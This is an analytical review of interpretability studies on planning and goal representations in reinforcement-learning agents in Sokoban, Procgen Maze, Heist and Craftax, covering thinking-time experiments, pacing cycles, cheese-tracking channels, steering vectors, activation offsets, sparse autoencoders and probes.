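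At least three other explanations fit the same numbers. The agent might use a single rule that scores every square by its closeness to both the cheese and the corner, and always head for the square with the best score. It might have no goal, only a habit of stepping towards cheese that is nearby in the picture and otherwise going up and to the right. Or it might pursue any cheese it detects, but often fail to detect cheese far from where it appeared in training. This last explanation fits the fact that the distance from the cheese to the corner is the most useful of the three measurements. Without that measurement, accuracy drops to 75.9%.

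Behaviour alone doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others. Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found channels that track the cheese.

### Judging planning by its effects

For Sokoban, the main question is whether the agent plans, and Guez and colleagues deliberately tried to answer it from behaviour. Many definitions of planning require an agent to simulate the future with an explicit model. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to imitate such a planner almost perfectly would count as planning under those definitions. They proposed judging planning by its effects instead. A planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra time.

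The DRC(3,3) agent did well on new levels and learned faster than the alternatives. The table shows the share of unfiltered test levels (the easiest set) that each type of network solved.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| Large residual network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which imagines outcomes with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
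| Value iteration network, built to imitate a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The networks designed for planning did worse than the general-purpose ones. But the table also shows that a network without memory can eventually solve 96% of these levels. Such a network can't carry a half-finished plan from one move to the next, so a high score on easy Sokoban levels is poor evidence of planning over time. The networks' scores differ more on harder levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own versions for two billion steps, the DRC solved 77% of medium levels and the residual network 59%.

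Guez and colleagues tested learning from little data by training agents on as few as 1,000 levels. With 10,000 training levels, the DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for the DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one tick. The bigger network generalised better, although one might expect it to memorise more. The researchers also tested agents trained only with four boxes on levels with seven. The DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5 points, compared with 18.5 for the smaller version.

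These results rule out memorised solutions. They don't show what the agent learned instead, since a good rule about when to push a box towards a target might work as well with seven boxes as with four.

### Time to think

Improvement with extra thinking time is the most distinctive of the three signs, because a fixed set of reflexes shouldn't do better when nothing on the board changes. Guez and colleagues disabled the agent's actions for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept computing. Success on medium levels rose by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM, whose memory is a flat list rather than a stack of grids, did not improve.

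Later papers give a more exact figure but attribute it to different sources. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps. Their 2025 paper attributes the 4.7% to Guez and colleagues and to repeating the first observation ten times. However, the original paper by Guez and colleagues gives only "about 5%" for up to ten steps. The 4.7% most likely comes from the 2024 measurements of a newly trained network, and therefore refers to six steps. Either way, the two groups trained their agents separately and found an effect of about the same size.

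The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions, and it seems to prevent a specific kind of mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues picked out the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. On these levels, the agent without extra time put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one example, it pushed a box to its target along a route that trapped another box. After six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in a different order and solved the level. These levels were selected because the agent failed them without extra time, so they show how it goes wrong but not how often.

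Extra thinking time can make the agent perform worse. In one level it took a less efficient route after thinking, and it solved another level with anywhere from 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. The network can apparently lose a solution it has already found, unlike an algorithm that keeps its best plan so far.

The improvement could have explanations other than planning. At nine layers per step, six thinking steps add 54 layers of computation. The network could use that extra depth to extend a plan, or just to work out which squares are dangerous for a box. Many calculations get better with repetition, including an iterative method for 1/√x that works without comparing alternatives. The network's memory is also blank at the start of a level, and it may need a few steps to fill with useful information of any kind.

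### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a small loop without moving any box, which gives it extra time to think. They call this pacing, and they define a cycle as a sequence of steps that starts and ends with the board in the same state. A cycle makes no progress on the puzzle and each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so training should have removed the habit unless it brought some benefit.

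After merging overlapping cycles, the researchers counted 13,702 on medium levels. Most started within the first five steps of a level, when the agent has had little time to compute and a bad push can still ruin it. If the agent paces to gain time, it should pace less when it is given time to think before moving. Consistent with this, six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps.

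In a second experiment, whenever the agent was about to walk a loop of N steps, the researchers held it still for N thinking steps and then let it continue. In at least 60% of levels, it followed the same path it had originally taken after the loop for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution on the training levels. So most of these loops affected the agent's later moves only by giving it time to think.

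In the third experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of the agent with a no-op, an action that does nothing, because the original had no way to stand still. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the version. The agents used the no-op more often when its penalty was lower. The total number of steps they spent in cycles, counting no-ops, stayed about the same or fell slightly. The agents seemed to need a certain amount of delay and to use whichever form of it had the lowest penalty. Their success rate fell from 70% to 60%. The researchers describe the two rates as similar, but the drop is not trivial.

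This last result is weaker than the other two. An agent that wasted steps for any reason, such as wavering between two routes, would also learn to waste them in a way that lost less reward. The result shows that the agent can do without the cycles, but not what it does with the time. Some cycles clearly have another cause, because the agent also walks in circles until time runs out when a level has become unsolvable. The researchers excluded these cycles from the no-op experiment, and they accept that a minority of the others may be accidental.

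A rough calculation suggests that pacing increases total reward only if the agent does it mainly when it would otherwise make a serious mistake. With a discount factor of 0.97, a delay of six steps reduces the value of all later rewards by about 17%, and the step penalties subtract up to 0.6 more. Six thinking steps raise success on medium levels only from about 77% to 81%, and the gain is even smaller on the easier training levels. An agent that paced before every level would therefore lose reward overall. Probes of the network support the idea that pacing is selective, since they show that the agent's plans are worse than usual when a pacing cycle begins.

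Pacing is therefore good evidence that training produced an agent that delays when delay is useful. Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the cycles deliberate, which is reasonable if it means that training favoured them. But the agent could pace without representing a decision to stop and think. It might simply move around until the signal for some push is strong enough.

### Planning or good heuristics

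Bush and colleagues ask the remaining question of whether these agents really plan or whether their planning-like behaviour comes from complex learned heuristics.

There is a formal way to ask such a question about goals. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ. On one, an agent produced it while pursuing some reward R. On the other, a "device" d produced it by following fixed reactions. Each explanation gets a total probability,

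p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where η says how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. If p_agt is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. They tried this on artificial paths through a grid. For paths that led straight to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path was goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it gave 0.07.

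The method worked as intended, but its devices reacted only to the type of square directly in front of them. A neural network that sees the whole board can react in far more sophisticated ways, and if the list of devices included those reactions, some of them would explain the paths as well as any goal does. Behaviour can show that an agent is more than a particular simple reflex, but it can't rule out every heuristic, because any recorded sequence of moves could have been produced by some set of heuristics.

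A similar problem arises when researchers look for signs of search. Taufeeque and colleagues counted how many partial solutions the A* algorithm examines before it solves each level, and compared this with the number of thinking steps the network needs. The two were only weakly related, so the network is unlikely to work like their version of A*. They point out that it could still be searching with a different heuristic.

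A Sokoban agent could show several signs of planning without ever representing a future move. For every square, it could keep a score for how good it would be to push a box there now, given the walls, the targets and the other boxes. It would improve the scores a little with each tick and wait to push until one was clearly the highest. This agent would handle new levels and extra boxes, because the same scoring rules apply to them. It would also play better after thinking steps, make fewer hasty pushes, and pace at the start of difficult levels. A planner would do all of this too, but its network would also represent the moves it is going to make later.

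## Editing the cheese location inside a maze-solving agent

In the maze agent, researchers looked for a goal rather than a plan. The agent has no memory, so it can't carry a plan from one move to the next. But information about the cheese has to get from the image to the choice of move, and a researcher might be able to change it along the way. Mini and colleagues edited activations about halfway through the network and often led the agent to squares that had no cheese.

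### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team built a maze editor and a display of the network's activations that updated whenever they changed the maze. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, went through the channels that changed when cheese was present and noticed channel 55. Its values were usually around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese to the left, the positive values moved left too. The researchers then inspected all 128 channels in the layer by eye and found eleven that follow the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

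Zeroing channel 55 had only a slight effect, which makes sense since eleven channels carry much the same information. Eleven is probably an undercount, because inspection by eye finds only patterns a person can recognise. A group of channels could jointly encode the cheese's location without any one of them showing a bright spot.

Earlier layers seem to have no such channels. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also inspected the network by eye. In the first layer, they found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners, but none that singled out the mouse or the cheese. In a layer from the next block, several channels marked the area around the mouse, but none marked only the cheese. The eleven channels are in that same block, after its first group of layers. The network therefore seems to build a separate signal for the cheese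 over several layers, rather than just passing along the cheese's pixels.

### Swapping activations between mazes

A channel that tracks the cheese might also carry information about the walls or the mouse. To test whether the eleven channels affect behaviour only by encoding the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues resampled them, replacing their values with those from a second maze.

The researchers tested this swap in 200 mazes at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The swap changed the agent's most likely action in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

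The swap did not necessarily fail in the other 60% of cases, because the action should stay the same if the new location lies in the same direction as the old one. The agent also often ignores real cheese, and it treated the swapped-in location similarly. It typically went to the matching spot when the second maze's cheese was near the top right, but usually went to the top right instead when that cheese was in the bottom-right corner. The 11% is more of a problem for the hypothesis, because it suggests that the channels also carry something other than the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues accept this, but describe the extra influence as weak.

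A second measurement makes it look less weak. For 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much a swap changed the action probabilities, averaged over all open squares. They did the same for eleven randomly chosen channels, for channel 55 alone, and for one randomly chosen channel, 52, alone.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
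| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's location matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of the change from swapping the eleven channels (0.88 out of 1.26) also occurs when the cheese hasn't moved. According to Mini and colleagues, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, found these numbers a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true.

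The team had two explanations. They may have picked channels that have a large effect on behaviour in general, so that any swap causes more disturbance. The average also counts every square equally, although most squares are in corridors where the mouse has little to decide, so a few large changes at forks can redirect the mouse but barely affect the average. The second explanation is a good reason to give more weight to the test at decision squares, but the team compared the channels with random ones only on the average over all squares.

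### One activation out of 32,768

The swaps replace 2,816 activations at once (eleven channels of 256 cells each). Mini and colleagues then tried changing just one. They chose a target square in the maze, found the matching cell in channel 55, set it to +5.5, and let the network compute its move. They repeated the edit in the same cell at every step.

The mouse often went to the target location and ignored the real cheese. The edit specified only the location, so the mouse had to find its own route there. For some targets the edit failed, and the mouse usually headed for the top-right corner, as it would have without the edit.

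The value of +5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal value at the cheese. The researchers chose it by trying different strengths on one maze. It may need to be this large because the other ten channels still mark the real cheese, and the edited cell has to outweigh them. This combination of activations never occurred in training, and the agent could easily have responded by wandering about. The team notes in its post that if the agent had used the cheese to locate the top-right corner, conflicting locations in channels 55 and 88 might have seriously damaged its ability to navigate.

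In a variation on the edit, the team set every value in channel 55 to −0.2, except for one high value at the target. The mouse was about as easy to redirect as before, and slightly less attracted to the real cheese, so the exact pattern of negative values seems to matter little. Editing channel 88 worked much like editing channel 55. Channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner, so the eleven channels are not exact copies of one another.

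### Scoring every square of the maze

To measure how well the edits work, Mini and colleagues needed a score that they could compare between near and distant targets. The probability of walking straight to a square is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the way, and it shrinks with distance even if the mouse is equally reliable at every step. They therefore used the geometric mean of those probabilities, which they call the normalized path probability. For a square s_n that is n steps from the start,

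P(s_n) = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

where p_i is the probability that the agent makes the correct i-th move. Suppose a square is ten steps away and the agent makes each correct move with probability 0.9. The chance of walking straight there is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The normalized path probability is the tenth root of that, which is 0.9 again.

The score averages over all the steps in a route, so it can be much higher than the agent's success rate. On another ten-step route, for example, the agent might make nine of the moves with probability 0.99 but take the correct turn at the only fork with probability 0.05. It would walk straight to the target less than 5% of the time, yet the score would be 0.73 because the nine reliable moves along corridors keep the average high.

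The researchers removed the cheese from 100 mazes and computed the score for each open square with the network unedited, with the matching cell of channel 55 set to +5.5, and with the matching cell in all eleven channels set to +1.0. They also computed it with real cheese on the square and no edits to the network. They drew the results as retargetability heatmaps, in which each square's colour shows its score when it is the target.

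In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. The gain is modest, but a stronger edit to channel 55 alone did not produce it. Both averages include squares that the mouse would have passed on its usual route to the top right, so they overstate the effect of the edits.

Real cheese worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for tracking cheese that they didn't find. That is likely, given how they picked the eleven channels, but the edits are also poor imitations of cheese. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect up to 100 cells of a channel in this layer, whereas the edit changes one. The cells also don't line up exactly with the squares of the maze, so the edited cell may partly cover a neighbouring square behind a wall. Some of the difference could therefore come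 from the eleven channels themselves. The researchers could have checked this by copying the full pattern for real cheese into those channels and computing the same scores.

### Why distant squares resist

The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. In the heatmaps, scores are highest along the path from there to the top right and fall as the target gets further from this path. Editing the seven channels that the researchers considered most effective gave an average score of about 0.9 for squares on the path and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. The edit raised the score at every distance, but most for targets close to the path, where the edited agent's score was up to about five times the unedited agent's.

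A member of the team estimated off the cuff that, in the largest mazes, the edits would bring the mouse to the top-left corner about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14% of the time. When the researchers measured the effect of maze size, the average score fell as mazes got bigger, although their first post had suggested that larger mazes allowed better control.

The agent may resist because it can't find its way to remote squares, or because it can but something else in the network outweighs the target. Real cheese helps to separate these explanations, because the agent has trouble with it in the same places. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a 2023 project on the same network, tested 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The unedited agent found it in only 40% of them. The project also found that channel 121,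 near the end of the network, has high activations when the agent is about to go up. Editing that channel alone raised the success rate to 52%.

The edit to channel 121 gave the mouse no new information about the cheese or the walls, so in at least some mazes the mouse already had what it needed to reach the cheese, but a competing influence was taking it elsewhere. Editing channel 55 leaves such influences in place. This doesn't account for all the failures, since the mouse still missed the cheese in almost half of the mazes after the edit to channel 121.

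The training setup plausibly explains the competition. The cheese was always at the top right, so heading there was useful before its exact location mattered. The network never had to learn to let a cheese signal from the bottom right override this tendency.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once with steering vectors. Write A(m, c, x) for the layer's 32,768 activations when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at x. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at the starting square:

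V_cheese = A(m, c, start) − A(m, no cheese, start)

At each later step, the researchers replaced the activations A with

A′ = A + αV_cheese

and let the network continue. Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector. They tried this in 100 mazes and recorded the probability that the agent would take the turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Mini and colleagues report that the median fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability increased noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Most of the lost probability went to the turn towards the top-right corner, so the mouse was still navigating and not just confused.

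Adding the vector (α = +1) did almost nothing. The researchers had first thought the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese, so adding it should have made the mouse keener. Grietzer suggested instead that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at one particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would change little because the network had already detected the cheese.

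If subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the agent, the vector should also work in a different maze with the cheese in the same place. The vector from one maze did work in another with different walls and the same cheese location, and it had no effect in a third where the cheese was elsewhere. Vectors generally transferred if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese. In a few it didn't, so hiding the cheese describes the effect well but not completely.

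Turner describes the top-right vector in a follow-up post. Not every maze fills the whole 25×25 grid, and the highest square that the mouse can reach on the right is often well below the true corner. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more strongly drawn to the top right when an open path led all the way there. Turner therefore took a maze m, opened such a path to make a modified maze m′, and subtracted:

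V_top-right = A(m′, c, start) − A(m, c, start)

(The paper prints the two mazes in the opposite order and leaves out the cheese in the modified one, but a caption in its appendix agrees with Turner's order.)

Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner. In one maze, the unedited mouse stopped well short of the corner, and adding the vector corrected this. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, whereas the cheese vector had an effect mainly when subtracted. Turner writes that he does not know the reason for this asymmetry.

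Grietzer's explanation for the cheese vector can be extended to the top-right vector. The top-right vector was made from a maze with an extra open path, so adding it may make the network detect a path that isn't there. Subtracting it would remove a path that the network hadn't detected anyway. On this reading, neither vector changes how much the agent wants anything. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top-right corner and that the vector raises it. They don't explain why subtracting the vector fails to lower the priority.

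Some results don't fit either account well. A top-right vector from one maze often worked in others, although an imaginary path would not always connect with the corridors there. A vector taken from a small maze led the mouse to the middle of a larger one. In a network trained with cheese in a 6×6 region, adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in the one maze that Turner mentions. Perhaps the cheese signal in that network was still weak enough for an increase to have an effect.

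The edits are surprisingly robust. Turner could add five times the top-right vector and still get sensible movement, though at twenty times the mouse became much more likely to go down or left. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects together. Subtracting the cheese vector also worked on Langosco and colleagues' other maze agents, except the one trained with cheese only in the corner square, which never goes out of its way for cheese. The result was less clear for the agent trained with cheese placed in a 2×2 region.

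The researchers chose where to apply the vectors by looking at the results. Turner tried subtracting the cheese vector at every available layer and kept the layer where the effect looked interesting. The results therefore show that such edits work well in at least one layer, but not that they would work equally well in any layer. One commenter on the original post expected the cheese vector to work in most places, because subtracting it from the image itself would erase the cheese. The commenter proposed that the layer where the subtraction stops working might be where the agent begins to plan. However, the subtraction could also fail in a late layer of an agent that doesn't plan, once the network has combined the cheese's location with other information.

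### A belief or a motivation?

Mini and colleagues described the circuits around channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter with the username CatGoddess asked why the channel wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change an agent's belief about its location but need not change its motivation to seek it. Similarly, a person who learns that a bakery has moved will walk to the new address but want bread as much as before.

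Grietzer replied that the channels seem to trigger slightly different computations. Channels 42 and 88 both mark the cheese, but each seems to make the mouse more likely to go there under somewhat different conditions. Grietzer saw each channel as a perceptual gate to a different part of the cheese-seeking behavior. This view reflects the team's interest in shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences on its decisions that different situations activate.

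In a second reply, the team defended the word "motivation". They defined cheese-seeking motivation as the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target, where the target's location tracks the cheese if there is any. By this definition, the cheese's location is one component of the motivation, so editing the location edits the motivation. They added that any motivation must consist of parts that don't individually look like motivations.

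Most of the evidence fits the view that channel 55 carries a belief about where the cheese is, rather than a goal of reaching it. The channel tracks the cheese everywhere, including places where the mouse won't go to get it. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese. When the researchers swapped in a cheese location far from the top right, the mouse ignored it, much as it would ignore real cheese there. These results are what we would expect if the edits changed the agent's information about the cheese while later layers still determined how much the cheese mattered. The best evidence for a goal is Grietzer's observation about channels 42 and 88, but it concerns how later layers use the channels, which the team said it didn't yet understand for any of the eleven.

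A later study of the same network distinguishes more directly between having information about the cheese and acting on it. *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) used mazes without internal walls and trained probes to detect whether cheese was present. Wherever the mouse was, the probes were very accurate throughout the network and perfect in most layers. Yet the cheese changed the mouse's direction only when the mouse was fairly close to it. As the mouse approached, the cheese had a growing effect on activations in the later layers. The cheese is visible in the image, so the probes' accuracy alone is unsurprising. Together, though, the results suggest that the network detects distant cheese but doesn't act on it, at least in open mazes, which are unlike anything in the agent's training. If the agent has something like a motivation, it is more likely to be in the later layers, where distance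 makes a difference, than in channel 55.

The distinction matters in practice because someone who can edit only the agent's belief about cheese can send the mouse to a chosen square, by making it act as if there were cheese there, but can't make it avoid cheese or visit two places in order. CatGoddess argued that this kind of control would fail with a cleverer agent, because there would be no reliable way to work out which false belief would lead to a desired behaviour, such as sorting balls into baskets by colour or stroking every cat it can find. Editing the agent's values might work better, if it has values in an identifiable place.

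A member of the team later replied, largely agreeing. They doubted that retargeting the search of a very capable system was practical and were more interested in how learned motivations are structured. For the narrower task of sending the mouse to a location, editing its belief about where the cheese is would be nearly as useful as editing its goal, as long as the mouse pursues the cheese, but this agent often goes to the corner instead.

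### Redirection without a visible search

The maze agent comes closest to passing the second of the four tests for retargetable search, which is whether changing the goal alone redirects behaviour. The researchers specified a location, and the agent produced the route itself. The +5.5 edit used an unnaturally high value, but the swaps, which also redirected the mouse, used values that the network had produced in other mazes.

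The agent only partly passes the first test, which is whether a goal is represented separately from the computations that pursue it. The eleven channels mostly encode the cheese's location, but they also encode other information, and the network probably tracks the cheese elsewhere as well. The channels also cover only one of the things the agent pursues. Mini and colleagues found a vector that strengthens the agent's tendency to go to the top right, but they did not find a set of channels that represents the corner as a location and that a researcher could edit to substitute a different one.

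The agent does poorly on the third test, competence with distant targets. The result looks better when compared with the same agent's performance on real cheese, though it is still lower. The 15×15 version of the agent would have been a fairer subject because it was trained with cheese spread over a much larger region.

The study provides no evidence on the fourth test, whether the agent generates alternatives and compares them. Its experiments show that the network uses the cheese's location to choose a suitable move, but not how it does so. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* offers a partial answer by examining the last convolutional layer, where high total activation in channel 121 goes with moving up, and in channel 73 with moving right. When the cheese was in the training region, high activation in channel 121 almost always meant that the way to the cheese was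 up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of cases with high activation in that channel, but this usually wasn't the way to the cheese. The project proposes that many components each add support for a particular action, some favouring moves towards the cheese and others moves towards the corner, and that the agent takes the action with the most total support.

Adding up pushes for the next move differs from comparing plans, because the pushes need not represent anything that happens after that move. The proposal leaves open how a component could detect that the route to the cheese goes up rather than right, which can depend on walls many squares away. The network might look ahead along each corridor, or it might use a procedure such as dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks off any open square with only one open neighbour, except the squares with the mouse and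 the cheese. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route between the two. Each round of filling needs information only from adjacent squares, which suits a convolutional network, though fifteen layers would limit how many rounds it could complete. If the cheese location changed, dead-end filling would produce a new route without predicting the result of any move or comparing routes.

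## Agents with several goals: keys in Heist and achievements in Craftax

The maze agent had one object to find, and researchers could redirect it by editing a few channels that track the cheese. In Heist, the right target changes up to three times within a level, so the agent has to work out which object to go to next as well as where it is. Craftax has dozens of achievements, and the player can often work towards several of them at once. If these agents represent their current target in one part of the network, a researcher should be able to find it and change it.

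### Blue first, even without locks

The Heist study, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town supervised by Jonathan Shock, used an agent that averaged a reward of 9.99 out of a possible 10 after about 800 million training steps. The agent earns reward only by reaching the gem, so keys are useful only because they open locks.

The author built a cross-shaped maze with no locks to see what the agent would choose. The arms held the blue, green and red keys and the gem, in an order that varied from trial to trial. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but 93% of the time it collected the blue key first. In training, every level with a blue key also had a blue lock, so going for the blue key first was always right.

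Langosco and colleagues saw a related habit in their modified version of Heist, where the agent collected keys it had no use for. Larger networks can have such habits too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that always succeeded in a grid world where it needed a key to unlock a door. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

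Other agents are much harder to predict. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al., 2023) found that agents generally pursue a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice between these is often inexplicable. The Heist agent is a convenient subject because it strongly prefers blue, which makes it easy to see when an edit has overridden that preference.

### The same channels at different strengths

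A channel's values depend on everything in the picture. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) notes that even the colours of the walls and background can change between Heist levels. The Heist study therefore compared the four objects within a single T-shaped maze, with an object at the end of one arm. At every step of the agent's walk through the maze, the study recorded the network's activations four times, each time with a different object in that position.

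In the later convolutional layers, the author found no equivalent of the cheese-tracking channels. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different average levels. During a walk, a channel's four averages rose and fell almost in parallel, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a. The author concluded that the network encodes the target's identity in how strongly the channels are active, not in which channels are active.

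The high correlations are not very surprising. The four pictures at each step differed only in one small object, so the averages would move together in any case as the agent's position changed. The different levels might also reflect only the different appearance of the keys and the gem. Changing the level would be a better test of whether it affects the agent's choice.

### Adding one number everywhere

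The author did this in the cross-shaped maze by adding the same number c to every activation in a layer:

A′ = A + c

In conv4a, an offset of +4.8 made the agent collect the green key first 94% of the time. Negative offsets made it more likely to collect the red key first, but it did so at most 52% of the time, at −5.8. The author tried a range of offsets and reported these peaks.

The edit adds the same offset to every cell, so it gives no information about where any object is, but the agent still found the green key in whichever arm it was. One reason may be that a uniform offset preserves the differences between cells, which leaves the layer's map of the maze intact. Many other steering methods tested in the same work, including vectors for particular objects like the cheese vector in Maze, gave much less control.

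The author suggests that the red key is a difficult target because it always came last among the keys in training, so the network learned most strongly not to pursue it first. Results from earlier layers make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. In conv2a, an offset of only +0.30 made the red key the first choice 75% of the time. The gem comes even later than the red key in training, but an offset in the first layer, conv1a, sent the agent to the gem 50% of the time, compared with at most 12% in conv2a and 3% in conv4a. How hard an object is to select therefore depends on the layer as well as on the object's place in the order. The author attributes the gem result to the first-layer edit taking effect before the network has combined the information that its usual order depends on.

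The offset is a limited way to set a goal. Nobody can tell in advance which number will select which object, and the author calls the method "somewhat unprincipled". At extreme offsets, the agent more often collected nothing. The test also used only objects that the agent already pursued in normal play, each at the end of its own arm. An agent could pass this test and still get lost on the way to a green key in a large, winding maze.

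### Where the agent still has to go

To find out what the activation levels represent, the author tracked them through whole episodes. They jumped whenever the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, for example, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. A map of the channel showed strongly negative values along the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. Once the agent had collected an object, the values around that object rose to nearly zero. The author calls this spatial gating.

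On this account, a channel's average value indicates how much of the level remains, so a positive offset makes the layer's activations resemble those from later in the game, when the agent has already taken the blue key and should go for the green one. This explains the switch to green but not the switch to red. A negative offset should resemble the start of the game, when blue is the right choice. The author is unsure why it leads to the red key instead and suggests some kind of "wraparound effect". The results in conv2a fit the account better because larger offsets went with later targets. The red key peaked at +0.30, and visits to the gem surged at +0.40.

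The author then tested spatial gating directly by setting the activations in three of the cross-shaped maze's four arms to zero. The corridors stayed open, but the agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of trials, whichever objects the zeroed arms contained, even when that meant passing up the blue key. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to get this result every time, and leaving out one of the 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

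The author considers this the strongest causal evidence in the study, because zero is within the normal range of these channels. The offsets and most of the single-cell edits push the network into states that it doesn't reach in normal play. In the single-cell edits, the same channel could draw the agent towards different objects depending on the value.

The role of the negative values is less clear. The study describes them both as marking areas worth visiting and as suppressing objectives whose turn has not yet come. If they suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should attract the agent to it. The agent stayed away, which supports the first description.

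The result also has a simpler explanation. Zeroing the channels in an arm may remove the network's information about the object there, along with any mark that the arm is worth visiting, and an agent that can detect only one of four objects will go to that one. Similarly, subtracting the cheese vector in Maze seems to have hidden the cheese. Writing strongly negative values into an empty corridor could separate the two explanations, because this should attract the agent only if those values mark places to visit.

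### A check for hidden features

The channels might also only seem to be shared. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie) illustrates this with five features stored in two neurons. If the Heist network did something similar, every channel might seem to respond to all the objects even though the network represented each object separately.

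A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating such features. It is a small additional network that takes in activations x and learns to reproduce them by way of a hidden layer. The hidden layer is larger than the input, but only a few of its units should be active at any one time. In the usual form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|h_i|

where x̂ is the reproduction, h_i is the activity of hidden unit i, and λ sets the penalty for activity. If the blue key had its own combination of channels, a hidden unit should come to stand for the blue key alone.

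The author trained five sparse autoencoders on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many hidden units as channels. When the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the real activations, the agent achieved 99.6% of its normal performance for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. But the hidden units were no more specialised than the channels. A single unit could redirect the agent to several different objects, depending on how strongly the author activated it. The author concluded that the network does use shared channels.

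This conclusion depends on how strong the penalty was. An autoencoder with four hidden units per channel can reproduce a layer perfectly by copying it, using one unit for a channel's positive values and another for its negative values. Only the penalty discourages this, and the nearly perfect reproduction might mean that the penalty was too weak to prevent it. Units that copied channels would behave like channels whether or not the network had hidden features.

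### What probes found in Heist

The author also trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object was the current target and which direction the agent should move in. The last three layers in the table are dense layers.

| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
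| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The author interprets this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers then compute how to reach it. The figures for the target fit this interpretation well. The figures for direction support it less clearly, because accuracy in conv3a is already within four percentage points of its highest value. High accuracy for the target is also not very surprising, since the target depends only on which objects are still on the board.

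The low figures can be misleading. The probe on the whole of conv1a did no better than guessing, yet five individual channels in that layer each detected the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five others did the same for the red key, and three did for the gem. A probe on the whole layer could have used only those channels, so its failure can't mean that the layer contains nothing useful about the objects. The result for fc3 is also odd. The author says the information there has been compressed into the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward, but if that layer determines the agent's moves, it must contain the direction in some form.

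### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

The main evidence that the Craftax agent has no explicit goals is that probes failed to find them. Thomas Bush, first author of the Sokoban probing paper, describes this work in *Searching for Goals* (2025). The aim was to find a goal inside an agent and replace it, as in Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search.

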